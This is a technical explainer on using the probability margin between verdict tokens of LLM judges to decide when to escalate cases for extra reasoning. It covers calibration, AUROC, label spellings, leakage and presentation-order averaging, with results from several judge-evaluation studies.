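# Confidence as a difficulty signal: does the probability margin between verdict tokens predict when extra reasoning helps?

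## Verdict tokens, margins and the choice to reason further

A large language model can judge text. Its prompt contains a question and two candidate answers, A and B, and it outputs the letter of the better answer. Developers use such LLM judges to compare chatbots, check claims against evidence and grade solutions, at a volume that human raters could not handle. The judge can output its letter at once, or it can first write several paragraphs of reasoning, which takes more time and money and only sometimes improves the verdict. Before it outputs a letter, the model assigns a probability to each one. When the two probabilities are close, the reasoning may be worth the extra time and money.

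In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) took verdicts from JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and its probabilities but no text. They kept the verdict where JEV's leading probability was high and sent the other cases to OpenAI's GPT-6. JEV cost 4.4 cents per 1,000 judgments, and GPT-6, with reasoning effort set low, cost about $12. Sending a case on for more reasoning, by the same model or another, is *escalation*. A *gate* is the rule that accepts a verdict or escalates the case, and its *threshold* is the confidence below which it escalates. A *cascade* is a cheap judge followed by a more expensive one that sees only the escalated cases.

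### From logits to the margin

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a single letter. At each position the network computes one number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Software usually reports the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0 for a token with probability 1 and more negative for less likely tokens.

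Suppose the judge's prompt asks for a single letter, and the next-token probabilities are 0.76 for "A" and 0.19 for "B". The remaining 0.05 lies on other tokens, such as a line break. "A" and "B" are the verdict tokens, the ones that state a decision. Their log-probabilities are −0.27 and −1.66, and the difference is

$$m = \log p(A) - \log p(B) = 1.39$$

The sign of $m$ gives the verdict. Its size $|m|$ is the *margin*, the log-probability of the leading verdict minus that of the runner-up. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives $\log p(A) = z_A - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$. The same sum appears in $\log p(B)$, so it cancels in $m = \log p(A) - \log p(B)$, leaving the difference of the two logits, $z_A - z_B$. The probability on other tokens therefore has no effect on the margin. If it grew from 0.05 to 0.5 while A stayed four times as likely as B, the margin would still be 1.39, though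 a judge that puts half its probability on other tokens is probably not following the format.

*Confidence* is the probability of the leading verdict after rescaling the verdict probabilities to sum to one. In the example it is 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.80. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a general method for a yes-or-no judge, which is to add up the probabilities of all tokens that express "yes", do the same for "no", and divide the "yes" total by the sum of both. The printed verdict shows only which option leads, so a judge prints "A" whether its margin is 0.02 or 6.

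With two labels, confidence is a function of the margin alone. If A leads, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $p(A)$ gives

$$c = \frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|m|}}$$

which is the logistic function of $|m|$. A margin of 0 means a confidence of 0.50, a margin of 1 means 0.73, 2 means 0.88, 3 means 0.95 and 5 means 0.993. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads, adds nothing new either. In the two-class case one probability fixes the whole distribution, as Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, pointed out, so the entropy is

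$$H = -c\log_2 c - (1-c)\log_2(1-c)$$

Entropy equals one bit at $c = 0.5$ and falls steadily to zero as $c$ approaches 1. Margin, confidence and entropy therefore rank two-label cases in the same order, with entropy reversed. A gate that escalates cases below a confidence of 0.9 would escalate the same cases if it used a margin below 2.20 or an entropy above 0.47 bits. If two studies use different measures on the same two-label outputs, any difference in how well the measures rank errors must come from something else, such as how each study handles probability on other tokens.

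With two labels, the probabilities sum to one, so there is only one free number and every sensible measure of doubt ranks cases in the same order. A third label, such as "tie", adds a second free number, and the measures can then disagree. Suppose one case has probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. The second case is more doubtful by confidence (0.45 against 0.50) and by entropy (1.54 bits against 1.07), but less doubtful by the margin in log probability (0.49 against 0.02). They disagree because confidence ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels, the margin ignores everything below second place, and entropy uses all three probabilities.

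### Direct and reasoned verdicts

A model gives a *direct verdict* without writing any reasoning first, and a *reasoned verdict* after writing its reasoning out. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, obtained both from the same models. For direct answers, they ended the prompt with a short cue such as "Answer:". For reasoned answers, they switched on the thinking modes built into the open-weight models Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. Their gate computes a confidence score $s$ from the direct answer, accepts that answer if $s \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold, and otherwise runs the question again with reasoning. Running a question again requires both passes, but the direct pass is only a few tokens long.

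The useful margin is the one on the direct verdict, given before any written reasoning. In an experiment in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the output format required a judge to fill in a reasoning field before its verdict field. Across 279 responses, the median probability of the verdict token was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. The written reasoning had already determined the verdict, so the token's probability carried almost no information about how close the decision had been.

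### Accuracy, discrimination and calibration

A judge's accuracy and discrimination are easy to confuse. *Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are correct. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks correct verdicts above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. It is usually measured by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random correct verdict has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence ranks verdicts no better than chance. Some papers score the detection of correct verdicts and others the detection of errors, but the AUROC is the same either way, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) note in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

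*Calibration* is agreement between stated probability and observed accuracy, so that verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. To check it, researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal of this plot, which is called a reliability diagram. The expected calibration error is the average distance between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its number of cases. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while other papers use bins of equal width, so calibration errors from different papers are only roughly comparable.

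In this invented example, two judges give the same ten verdicts, seven of them correct, with different confidence.

| Case | Verdict | Confidence, judge 1 | Confidence, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2 | right | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 3 | right | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 4 | right | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 6 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 7 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 8 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 |
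| 9 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Judge 1 has a calibration error of zero on these cases, with one bin per confidence value, because four of its five verdicts at 0.80 are right, as are three of its five at 0.60. But its confidence is poor at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Of the 21 ways to pair a right verdict with a wrong one, the right verdict has the higher confidence in 8, the two tie in 10, and the wrong verdict has the higher confidence in 3. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (8 + 5) / 21, or 0.62. Judge 2 is overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.29, but its AUROC is 1.

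Judge 2 is better for a gate. A threshold of 0.97 escalates exactly its three errors. With judge 1, a threshold of 0.70 escalates half the cases and still misses one error. A judge with a confidence of 0.70 on all ten cases would also be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate any case from any other. Calibration becomes important when the confidence is used as a probability, for instance when an operator derives the threshold from the cost of an error. Poor calibration is also often easier to fix than poor ordering. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, changes every two-label confidence without changing the order of the cases.

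### Two claims to test apart

Gating on the margin is justified only if small margins mark likely errors and reasoning improves the verdicts in those cases. Testing the first condition requires only direct verdicts, their margins and the correct answers. Testing the second also requires a reasoned verdict on each of the same cases, because reasoning can turn a wrong verdict right (a *repair*) or a right verdict wrong (a *breakage*). Suppose the judge is right on 95% of its high-margin cases but on only 60 of 100 low-margin ones, so small margins do mark the cases where errors are more likely. If reasoning then repairs 15 of those 100 verdicts and breaks another 15, the judge is still right on only 60 after 100 rounds of reasoning.

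Even a net gain on low-margin cases does not settle it, since reasoning might help high-margin cases just as much. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore compare each gate with a random choice of cases. If a share $r$ of the cases gets reasoning at random, the expected accuracy is

$$(1-r)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{direct}} + r\,\text{Acc}_{\text{reasoned}}$$

and a confidence signal earns its place only by beating that figure at the same $r$.

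Reasoning before giving a verdict does not always make a judge more accurate. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 13 small models, none above 14 billion parameters, judge whether a student's solution was correct, given a reference answer. Each model judged once with a limit of ten tokens and once with room for 8,192 tokens of reasoning. The quick verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 judges on mathematics, while the reasoned verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 on general tasks such as commonsense inference. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, but lowered the accuracy of Phi-4, the best judge overall, from 89.6% to 87.2% across all eight datasets.

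Part of the mathematics result may come from the prompts, since the quick prompt instructed the judge to look only at the final answer and the reasoning prompt asked for a step-by-step check. The results are also averages over whole datasets, so reasoning could help the low-margin cases while hurting the rest. But any gate will send both right and wrong verdicts for further reasoning. If reasoning changes more of those verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right, the gate lowers accuracy, however well the margin ranks errors.

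### Where the idea comes from

Most of the history concerns the claim about errors. In papers on pattern recognition from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Hellman and Raviv state his rule for two classes, which rejects a case if the larger class probability falls below a threshold. The threshold is at least one half and depends on the relative losses from an error and a rejection. Raising it rejects more cases and leaves fewer errors among those accepted. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the modern form, which rejects a case when the expected loss from predicting is at least the loss from rejecting. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of 0.2, the classifier should decline when the larger probability is 0.8 or lower.

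Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are true, and a language model only estimates them. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn that a reject rule based on the predictor's own confidence depends heavily on the quality of that confidence. Chow's rule also gives rejection a fixed penalty, which is reasonable if a competent person handles the rejected case. A verdict reached by further reasoning may be wrong, more often on some cases than on others, so the rule's optimality does not carry over to deciding when to reason further.

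Around 2001, researchers began to use the gap itself in active learning, where a program selects which unlabelled examples a person should label next. Their *margin sampling* picks the example with the smallest difference in probability, not log probability, between its two most likely labels. They took the person's label as correct, so they did not consider whether extra effort helps either.

Hendrycks and Gimpel brought the idea to neural networks by using the largest softmax probability to detect errors in image, text and speech tasks. Its AUROC was 0.97 on handwritten digits and 0.82 on film review sentiment. But the probabilities themselves were misleading. The digit classifier assigned an average probability of 86% to its wrong answers and 91% to its answers on random noise.

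Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested language models of up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the possible answers with letters, so that each answer corresponded to one token, the largest models' probabilities were well calibrated across a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Without the list, models would split their probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and a longer phrase naming the first US president. Chen, Chen and Yen (2026) build on this format in *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference*. They keep a small model's answer only if the most probable letter has a probability of at least 0.9 and a separate trained classifier also predicts success. Otherwise, they pass the question to a larger model.

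*Optimising Calls to Large Language Models with Uncertainty-Based Two-Tier Selection* (2024), by Ramirez and colleagues, had already used the margin to decide when to spend more computation. Its method took the difference in plain probability between a small model's top two tokens at the first output position, and called a large model when that difference was small. The method needed no extra trained network and was the best or second-best in 25 of 27 set-ups. Instead of calling a large model, Lewis-Lim and colleagues used the same model's reasoning mode. With GPT-OSS-20B, the margin picked cases for reasoning better than chance at every budget they tried. With Qwen3-8B, neither the margin nor any of the three other signals they tested did so consistently.

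## How to read the margin from a model's output

To read a margin from an ordinary language model, a developer fixes the labels, makes the model answer immediately, finds the output position that holds the verdict, and adds up the probability of every spelling of each label. If the prompt lists candidates, the developer also repeats the call with their order changed and averages the results. A mistake at any step usually still produces a plausible confidence, so each step needs its own check.

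### Fixing the labels

The labels should begin with different tokens, because the probabilities at one position cover only the next token. If a tokenizer splits both "not supported" and "not enough evidence" after "not", the first position gives only their combined probability. Single letters and short words such as "Yes" and "No" avoid this problem. With longer labels, the developer has to run the model over each label's text and multiply the probabilities of its tokens.

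The list also needs a label for every kind of case that will come up. Rescaling divides all the probability among the listed labels, so the confidence cannot show that a missing label would have fitted better. In *Cherry-pick Override*, three models voted on whether evidence supported a claim, and the benchmark labelled 150 of the claims "conflicting". When the models could choose only "supports", "refutes" or "not enough evidence", the majority chose "supports" or "refutes" on 88.7% of those 150 claims. When "conflicting" was added to the list, that fell to 18.7%.

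Part of the fall came from the prompt, which explained at length when to choose "conflicting" and gave three worked examples. Four newer judges picked a direction on 21% to 48% of these claims with the long prompt, and on 59% to 64% with a prompt that described each label in one clause. A developer who rewrites the label definitions should expect different verdicts and measure the margins again.

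The probability a model gives an answer also depends on the form of the question. Li and colleagues asked JEV the same two-way questions in several forms, using 48 examples. The probability of the same answer differed by 0.055 on average between a choice of two labels and a yes-or-no question. JEV's "yes" probabilities for "Is it A?" and "Is it B?" should have summed to one, but the sum was off by 0.045 on average. Some of this may come from rounding and from packing several questions into one request. Still, a threshold of 0.90 tuned on one form would escalate different cases on another.

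### Making the model answer at once

Many models write out their reasoning even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters. For *requested* answers, the prompt asked for only the final answer. For *forced* answers, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and let the model generate at most 16 more tokens.

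Averaged over models, 43% of the requested answers were longer than 16 tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, as were 43% on the competition problems of MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, which tests logic and language. The share for individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. Even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of the GSM8K answers were long. Length is a rough but useful sign of reasoning. A language model that read a sample of the answers found a reasoning step in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K, and in at most 1% of the short ones on any of the three benchmarks.

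This is awkward for a gate because the models reasoned more on harder questions. For each model, Ariel and colleagues scored a question's difficulty by how often the other models' forced answers were wrong. Each 10-point increase in difficulty multiplied the odds of a long answer by 1.11 on both mathematics benchmarks. The cases without a clean direct verdict are therefore disproportionately hard ones, where a small margin would be most useful.

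Unrequested reasoning also distorts any test of whether escalation helps. With its reasoning mode off, the commercial model Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points on MATH-500 from step-by-step reasoning when compared with requested answers, but 16.0 points when compared with forced answers. A developer who mistook the requested answers for direct verdicts would see almost no reason to escalate. These tests used questions with mostly free-form answers, so the shares may be different for a judge that chooses between two labels. Developers can easily check for unrequested reasoning by looking at any reply longer than the one or two tokens a verdict takes.

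To force a direct verdict from an open-weight model, the developer adds an opening such as "Verdict:" to the model's reply and reads the probabilities for the next token, without generating any text. The opening should not end in a space. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so " Yes" is the normal continuation of "Verdict:", and a trailing space produces an unusual token sequence.

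A token limit alone does not make a model start with its verdict. A model about to write "Let me compare the two answers" will still start with "Let", and the limit will only cut the reply short. If the interface does not let the developer begin the reply, the prompt can include solved examples instead. Five example questions with bare answers cut the share of long GSM8K answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. Beginning the reply or adding examples can also change the answers themselves. The examples raised accuracy, measured with forced answers, by 2.87 points, and one model's answers changed unusually when the researchers began its reply.

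Some models may be unable to give a direct verdict. Ariel and colleagues note that three leading developers no longer let users turn off reasoning in their current flagship models. Even if such a model's visible answer is short, the model may have reasoned in a separate part of the output. If the usage record lists any reasoning tokens, the model reasoned, and the direct verdict has to come from another model.

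### Finding the verdict token

The verdict token may not be the first token of the reply, because a line break, quotation mark or formatting symbol can precede it. In structured output, it comes after the name of the verdict field. *Cherry-pick Override* describes two failed attempts to read the probabilities of its four verdicts.

The first attempt told the judge to answer with a single letter, but the first token was not always a verdict letter. When it was, the next most likely tokens were punctuation and fragments of text, while the other three verdict letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30, or less than one chance in ten billion. Subtracting the second-highest log-probability from the highest would have compared a verdict with a punctuation mark. The same subtraction can also compare " Yes" with "yes", two spellings of the same verdict. A program should therefore look up each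 verdict's log-probability by its label instead of using the two most likely tokens.

The second attempt found the right token in the judge's structured output, but the field for written reasoning came before it. The median probability of the verdict token in that run was 1.000. The judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, gave one-sided verdicts on 57 claims with conflicting evidence, and "conflicting" was not among the twenty most likely tokens for any of them. In a separate run, the same model listed the evidence for and against each claim before its verdict. It had listed evidence for the opposite side before 27 of its 58 one-sided verdicts on such claims, although the probabilities from the second attempt make the correct label look as if it was never a plausible choice.

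Putting the verdict field first prevents the reasoning from affecting the verdict's probability, because a model generates its tokens in order.

A developer can spot the problem when confidence is almost exactly 1 on nearly every case, including those the model gets wrong. High confidence alone is weaker evidence. In *Auditing the Judge*, three models graded their own solutions to mathematics problems with a direct yes or no. Depending on the model and dataset, between 68% and 96% of the "yes" probabilities lay within 0.02 of 0 or 1, but the probabilities still ranked correct solutions above wrong ones much better than chance. Small differences near 0 or 1 can be informative, as long as the software preserves them.

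### Adding up the spellings

A vocabulary usually has several tokens for the same label, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Let $V_\ell$ be the set of tokens that express label $\ell$. The *summed label mass* is

$$P(\ell) = \sum_{t \in V_\ell} p(t) = \sum_{t \in V_\ell} e^{\log p(t)}$$

If $\ell_1$ is the label with the largest mass and $\ell_2$ the runner-up, then

$$m = \log P(\ell_1) - \log P(\ell_2), \qquad c = \frac{P(\ell_1)}{\sum_\ell P(\ell)}, \qquad \lambda = 1 - \sum_\ell P(\ell)$$

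The margin $m$ and confidence $c$ now use summed probabilities instead of single-token probabilities, and $\lambda$ is the *leakage*, the total probability on tokens that express no label. The sums have to be over probabilities, because adding log-probabilities would multiply the probabilities.

Suppose an interface returns these four values at the verdict position:

| Token | Log-probability | Probability | Label |
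|---|---|---|---|
| " Yes" | −0.70 | 0.497 | Yes |
| "yes" | −2.00 | 0.135 | Yes |
| " No" | −1.20 | 0.301 | No |
| "no" | −3.00 | 0.050 | No |

The summed masses are 0.632 for "Yes" and 0.351 for "No", with a leakage of 0.017. The margin is log(0.632 / 0.351) = 0.59, and the confidence is 0.632 / 0.983 = 0.643. Using only the two most common spellings would give a margin of 0.50 and a confidence of 0.622.

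Counting only one spelling of each verdict can reverse the result. If " Yes" has a probability of 0.40, "yes" 0.05, " No" 0.35 and "no" 0.15, the most likely token is " Yes", but the two spellings of "No" total 0.50 and the two spellings of "Yes" total 0.45. This can only happen when the decision is close, which is when a gate relies on the margin.

The developer also has to decide which tokens belong in each set. A loose rule, such as accepting every token that begins with "no" in any capitalization, includes words unrelated to the verdict. *Auditing the Judge* found that 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 matched such a rule, including " not" and " November". Even so, the loose rule and an exact list of spellings gave AUROCs within 0.0011 of each other across six combinations of model and dataset, because the verdict tokens were nearly always the most probable and the stray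 matches had little probability. The choice would matter more for a judge with more leakage. If such a judge is about to write "Not enough information to tell", the loose rule counts the opening word as a "No". An exact list avoids this error and requires nothing extra.

The same study shows how much information is lost by reading only the printed verdict. When Qwen2.5 7B graded its own GSM8K solutions, the AUROC for separating correct solutions from wrong ones was 0.582 with the printed yes or no and 0.873 with the probability of "yes". Rounding the probability can lose some of that advantage. For Gemma 3 on GSM8K, 1,270 of 1,319 probabilities were at most 0.02 or at least 0.98, so rounding to two decimals would reduce them to six values. Storing the log-probabilities as the interface returns them and computing the masses afterwards is safer. The stored values can also be checked later.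 *Auditing the Judge* recomputed every "yes" probability and compared it with the value on file, which exposed an outdated set of saved distributions that other checks had missed.

### Leakage and missing log-probabilities

Rescaling the verdict probabilities to sum to 1 hides leakage, the probability that went to other tokens. A judge with 0.60 on "Yes" and 0.40 on "No" has a confidence of 0.60, and so does a judge with 0.06 on "Yes", 0.04 on "No" and 0.90 on other tokens. The second judge's confidence describes a choice it would rarely have made at that position. So the leakage and the tokens that received it belong in the log next to the margin. Probability on "Let" or "To" suggests that the model was about to reason. A line break or a formatting symbol suggests that the verdict comes one or two tokens later. An unexpected spelling of a verdict should go on that label's list.

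High leakage is best treated as a failed reading. Li and colleagues sent every invalid output from a first judge to the stronger judge, regardless of the first judge's confidence. A developer can do the same with cases whose leakage exceeds a fixed limit.

Commercial interfaces that return log-probabilities typically list only the twenty most likely tokens, which is usually enough for a direct yes or no. When *Auditing the Judge* recomputed its scores from the top twenty, the AUROC changed by less than 0.0001 in every test. Both labels were missing from the list in at most 7 of 4,883 cases, and the study assigned those a neutral probability of 0.5. The list can omit a label when there are more labels and the model reasons first, as in the gpt-oss-120b run, where "conflicting" was missing from the top twenty in all 57 cases.

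If only the runner-up label is missing, the list still gives a lower bound on the margin. Every unlisted token is at most as likely as the last one listed, whose probability is $p_{20}$. A label with $k$ spellings, none of them listed, therefore has a mass of at most $k\,p_{20}$, and

$$m \geq \log P(\ell_1) - \log (k\,p_{20})$$

With a leading mass of 0.97, four missing spellings and a twentieth log-probability of −9, the margin is at least 7.6 and the confidence at least 0.999. A gate can accept that case without the exact value. Setting the missing probability to zero would make the margin infinite, which would break averages and plots.

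Some interfaces don't return log-probabilities, and whether they do depends on the host as well as the model. *Cherry-pick Override* ran its main tests of gpt-oss-120b on the hosting service Groq, where log-probabilities were unavailable even though anyone can download the model's weights. It therefore collected them through another host, using the same prompt and again always taking the most likely token. The two hosts gave the same verdict on only 217 of 279 cases. On the second host, 28 cases changed from a direction to "conflicting" and 5 changed from "conflicting" to a direction.

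Without repeated runs on each host, ordinary variation between runs could explain part of that disagreement. Even so, a developer should take verdicts and margins from the same host. Before building a gate, it is worth checking the documentation for the exact model, host and reasoning setting, then sending a test request, because support for a model may not cover every host and setting.

When no interface gives access to token probabilities, people often ask the model to write its probabilities in the reply. Li and colleagues did this with the language models they compared with JEV. These numbers are generated text, so they are a different signal from the margin and need to be tested separately.

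### Averaging over presentation orders

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first or second. To reduce this effect, Li and colleagues showed every pair in both orders. Let $p_1(x,y)$ be the probability that the judge gives to the first answer when $x$ comes first and $y$ second. The averaged probability of answer A is

$$\bar p(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_1(A,B) + 1 - p_1(B,A)\right]$$

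The term $1 - p_1(B,A)$ is the probability of A when A comes second. Suppose the judge gives the first answer 0.70 when A is first and 0.55 when B is first. A's probabilities are then 0.70 and 0.45, which average 0.575. If the judge instead gives the first answer 0.95 in both orders, A's average is 0.50, so a pure position preference becomes a tie, which any gate would escalate.

Averaging the signed margins, $\log p(A) - \log p(B)$, gives a different result from averaging the probabilities. If A has a probability of 0.99 in one order and 0.40 in the other, the average probability is 0.695. The signed margins are 4.60 and −0.41, and their average of 2.09 corresponds to a confidence of 0.89. A near-certain verdict in one order can therefore outweigh a contrary verdict in the other. Averaging the probabilities is the more cautious choice for a gate that should detect disagreement between the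 orders.

Li and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two answers flipped JEV's verdict on 3.7% of 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, a set of chatbot answers with preference labels, and on 11.1% of 350 pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is correct and the other is wrong. Flips were concentrated at low confidence. The verdict flipped on 46% of pairs with a confidence below 0.6 in the original order, on 22%, 10% and 1.5% in the next three confidence bands, and on only 3 of the 1,293 pairs at 0.9 or above. A gate that used only the original order and escalated pairs below 0.9 would have escalated 92 of the 95 pairs that flipped.

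Other judges flipped while confident. Qwen3.5 27B stated a confidence of 0.9 or more in 70% of its flips, Gemini 3 Flash in 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 52%. GPT-6 did so in none of its 23. These models wrote their probabilities as numbers, so the comparison does not establish how their token margins would behave. It does show that high confidence in one order can be an artefact of that order, and that developers have to test each judge for this.

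Averaging helped those less stable judges most. It raised the AUROC for errors from 0.692 to 0.833 for Qwen3.5 and from 0.817 to 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For JEV, it raised accuracy from 89.9% to 90.7%, a gain that could be as small as zero, while the AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.858. JEV's cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy whether the gate used one order or both. The second call is therefore an inexpensive precaution with a stable judge, but it matters more with an unstable one, because a gate that uses only one order will accept verdicts that swapping the order would have reversed.

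With more than two candidates, the developer can rotate them so that each one appears once in every position. JEV picked the same candidate in all four rotations on 87 of 100 four-candidate prompts. Averaging the rotations made the confidence better at ranking errors, raising the AUROC from 0.815 to 0.854, but accuracy fell from 72% to 70% and the calibration error rose from 0.046 to 0.106. A threshold set on single-order readings would therefore need resetting. For a yes-or-no question about one item, the developer can run an equivalent check by swapping the order in which the prompt names the labels.

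### Decision models

A *decision model*, such as JEV, takes some text, a question and a list of allowed labels, and returns one probability per label without generating any text. The reader therefore doesn't have to search for the verdict token or match its spellings. Li and colleagues reproduce a JEV request whose text contains a ledger entry recording a delivery of 11 crates and a claim that repeats it. The instructions ask how the claim relates to the evidence and briefly define each of three labels. JEV returns 1.0 for "supported" and 0.0 for both "contradicted" and "unknown".

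The developer still has to choose the wording, test the order of the candidates and know what the returned numbers mean. JEV's response includes a "confidence" field, but the company does not publish its formula. Li and colleagues ignored the field and used the largest label probability, which ranked cases in almost the same order.

Rounding is a bigger limitation, because JEV's confidence was exactly 1 on 2,332 of 4,850 items, nearly half. With two labels, the other label's probability is then 0 and the margin is infinite, so a gate on such a service should use confidence instead. Of those 2,332 verdicts, 97.8% were correct, and no threshold can separate the errors from the correct verdicts because they all have the same confidence.

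Li and colleagues tested twenty-one decision models with downloadable weights, which appeared while their study was running. The best reached 89.0% accuracy on the 4,850 items, against 88.3% for JEV, a difference within sampling error. Most of the larger models answered in 42 to 245 milliseconds on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Some of the smaller ones cut off long inputs without reporting an error. One version of the open model Laya accepted only 512 tokens, including the instructions and label definitions. A judge can return a valid probability even when part of the answer it is judging has been cut off, so the developer should count the tokens before sending them.

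One of the twenty-one, reflex, uses an ordinary language model, Qwen3.8-27B, with no extra training for decisions, and reads its label probabilities in two option orders, much as a developer would by hand. It scored 83.5%, while nine models trained for decisions from the same base scored between 85.2% and 89.0%. Its confidence was also the worst at predicting errors among the open models of 26 to 31 billion parameters, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.86 for the best.

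## How well a small margin marks likely errors

A developer can test whether a judge's errors collect at small margins by sorting its direct verdicts on cases with known answers into confidence bands and computing the accuracy in each band. Accuracy should rise with confidence. The bands also show how many errors have high confidence, which matters because a gate will accept those verdicts. The AUROC summarizes in one number how well confidence ranks correct verdicts above incorrect ones, so the developer can compare judges and tasks.

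### Measuring the AUROC

An AUROC should be reported with a confidence interval, whose width depends mainly on how many errors the sample contains. If a judge makes eight errors in 100 cases and its AUROC is 0.88, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval at about 0.72 to 1. The bootstrap gives an interval without a formula. The developer draws a new sample of the same size from the labelled cases, with replacement, recomputes the AUROC, repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. When several cases come from the same question, the developer should draw whole questions instead of single cases, because verdicts on related cases tend to be right or wrong together. Li and colleagues resampled their JEV results this way 2,000 times.

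An AUROC computed over several tasks can be well above 0.5 even when confidence does not predict errors within any of them. Suppose a judge has a confidence of 0.95 on every chat comparison and gets 95 of 100 right. On every coding comparison it has a confidence of 0.70 and gets 70 of 100 right. Confidence never changes within a task, so the AUROC for each task is 0.5. Over all 200 cases it is 0.72, because most of the errors are in coding, where confidence is lower. A gate based on this signal would escalate every coding comparison and no chat comparison. The developer could do the same without reading any probabilities. The developer therefore has to repeat the test within each task, and within each kind of case that might mislead the judge.

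Papers also use the AUROC to measure how well the probability of "yes" separates cases whose true answer is yes from cases whose true answer is no. A high score on this measure does not mean that confidence separates wrong verdicts from right ones. Suppose a judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on 90 of 100 yes cases and 10 of 100 no cases, and a probability of 0.1 on the rest. The AUROC for separating yes cases from no cases is 0.90. But every verdict, whether yes or no, has a confidence of 0.9, so the AUROC for errors is 0.5, and no confidence threshold can separate the 20 wrong verdicts from the 180 right ones.

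### JEV's accuracy at each level of confidence

Li and colleagues ran the test on 4,850 items: 1,500 RewardBench pairs, 350 JudgeBench pairs and 3,000 answers from HaluEval, a benchmark for hallucinations (facts a model has made up). Each HaluEval item contains a question, some evidence and one answer, and the judge decides whether the evidence supports the answer. Half of the answers are correct and half contain a hallucination. For the pairs, confidence is the average over both presentation orders. GPT-6 judged the same items.

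| JEV's confidence | Items | JEV right | GPT-6 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 214 | 55% | 70% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 892 | 71% | 76% |
| 0.9 to just under 1 | 1,412 | 90% | 89% |
| Exactly 1 | 2,332 | 98% | 98% |

JEV was right on 55.1% of items in the lowest confidence band, barely above chance, and on 97.8% of those in the highest. Items with confidence below 0.9 made up 23% of the total but accounted for about 64% of JEV's errors.

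GPT-6's accuracy on the same items rose from 69.6% to 97.8%. GPT-6 was not given JEV's verdicts or probabilities, so JEV's low confidence must reflect something about the items that makes both models more likely to be wrong. At a confidence of exactly 1, the two judges were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of the 2,332 items.

The AUROC was 0.88 on RewardBench, 0.73 on JudgeBench and 0.83 on HaluEval. The approximation used above gives intervals of about 0.84 to 0.92 for RewardBench and 0.66 to 0.80 for JudgeBench, so the difference between those two is unlikely to be due to chance. JudgeBench covers expert knowledge, logic, mathematics and code, where a judge often has to work out the answer before it can tell which response is right.

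The error rate at the same confidence also varied by benchmark. Among verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or above, JEV was wrong on 1.8% of the RewardBench pairs, 5.7% of the JudgeBench pairs and 6.9% of the HaluEval answers. A developer who applied the error rate from ordinary chat comparisons to mathematics would expect about a third of the errors that occurred.

A more accurate judge can have confidence scores that are worse at marking its errors. On JudgeBench, with each pair shown in a single order, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 87.4% of pairs and JEV on 78.6%. But 68% of Gemini's errors had a stated confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 12% of JEV's, and the AUROC of its confidence was 0.63, compared with 0.75 for JEV. Gemini wrote its probabilities as text, and its token probabilities might have separated errors from correct verdicts better.

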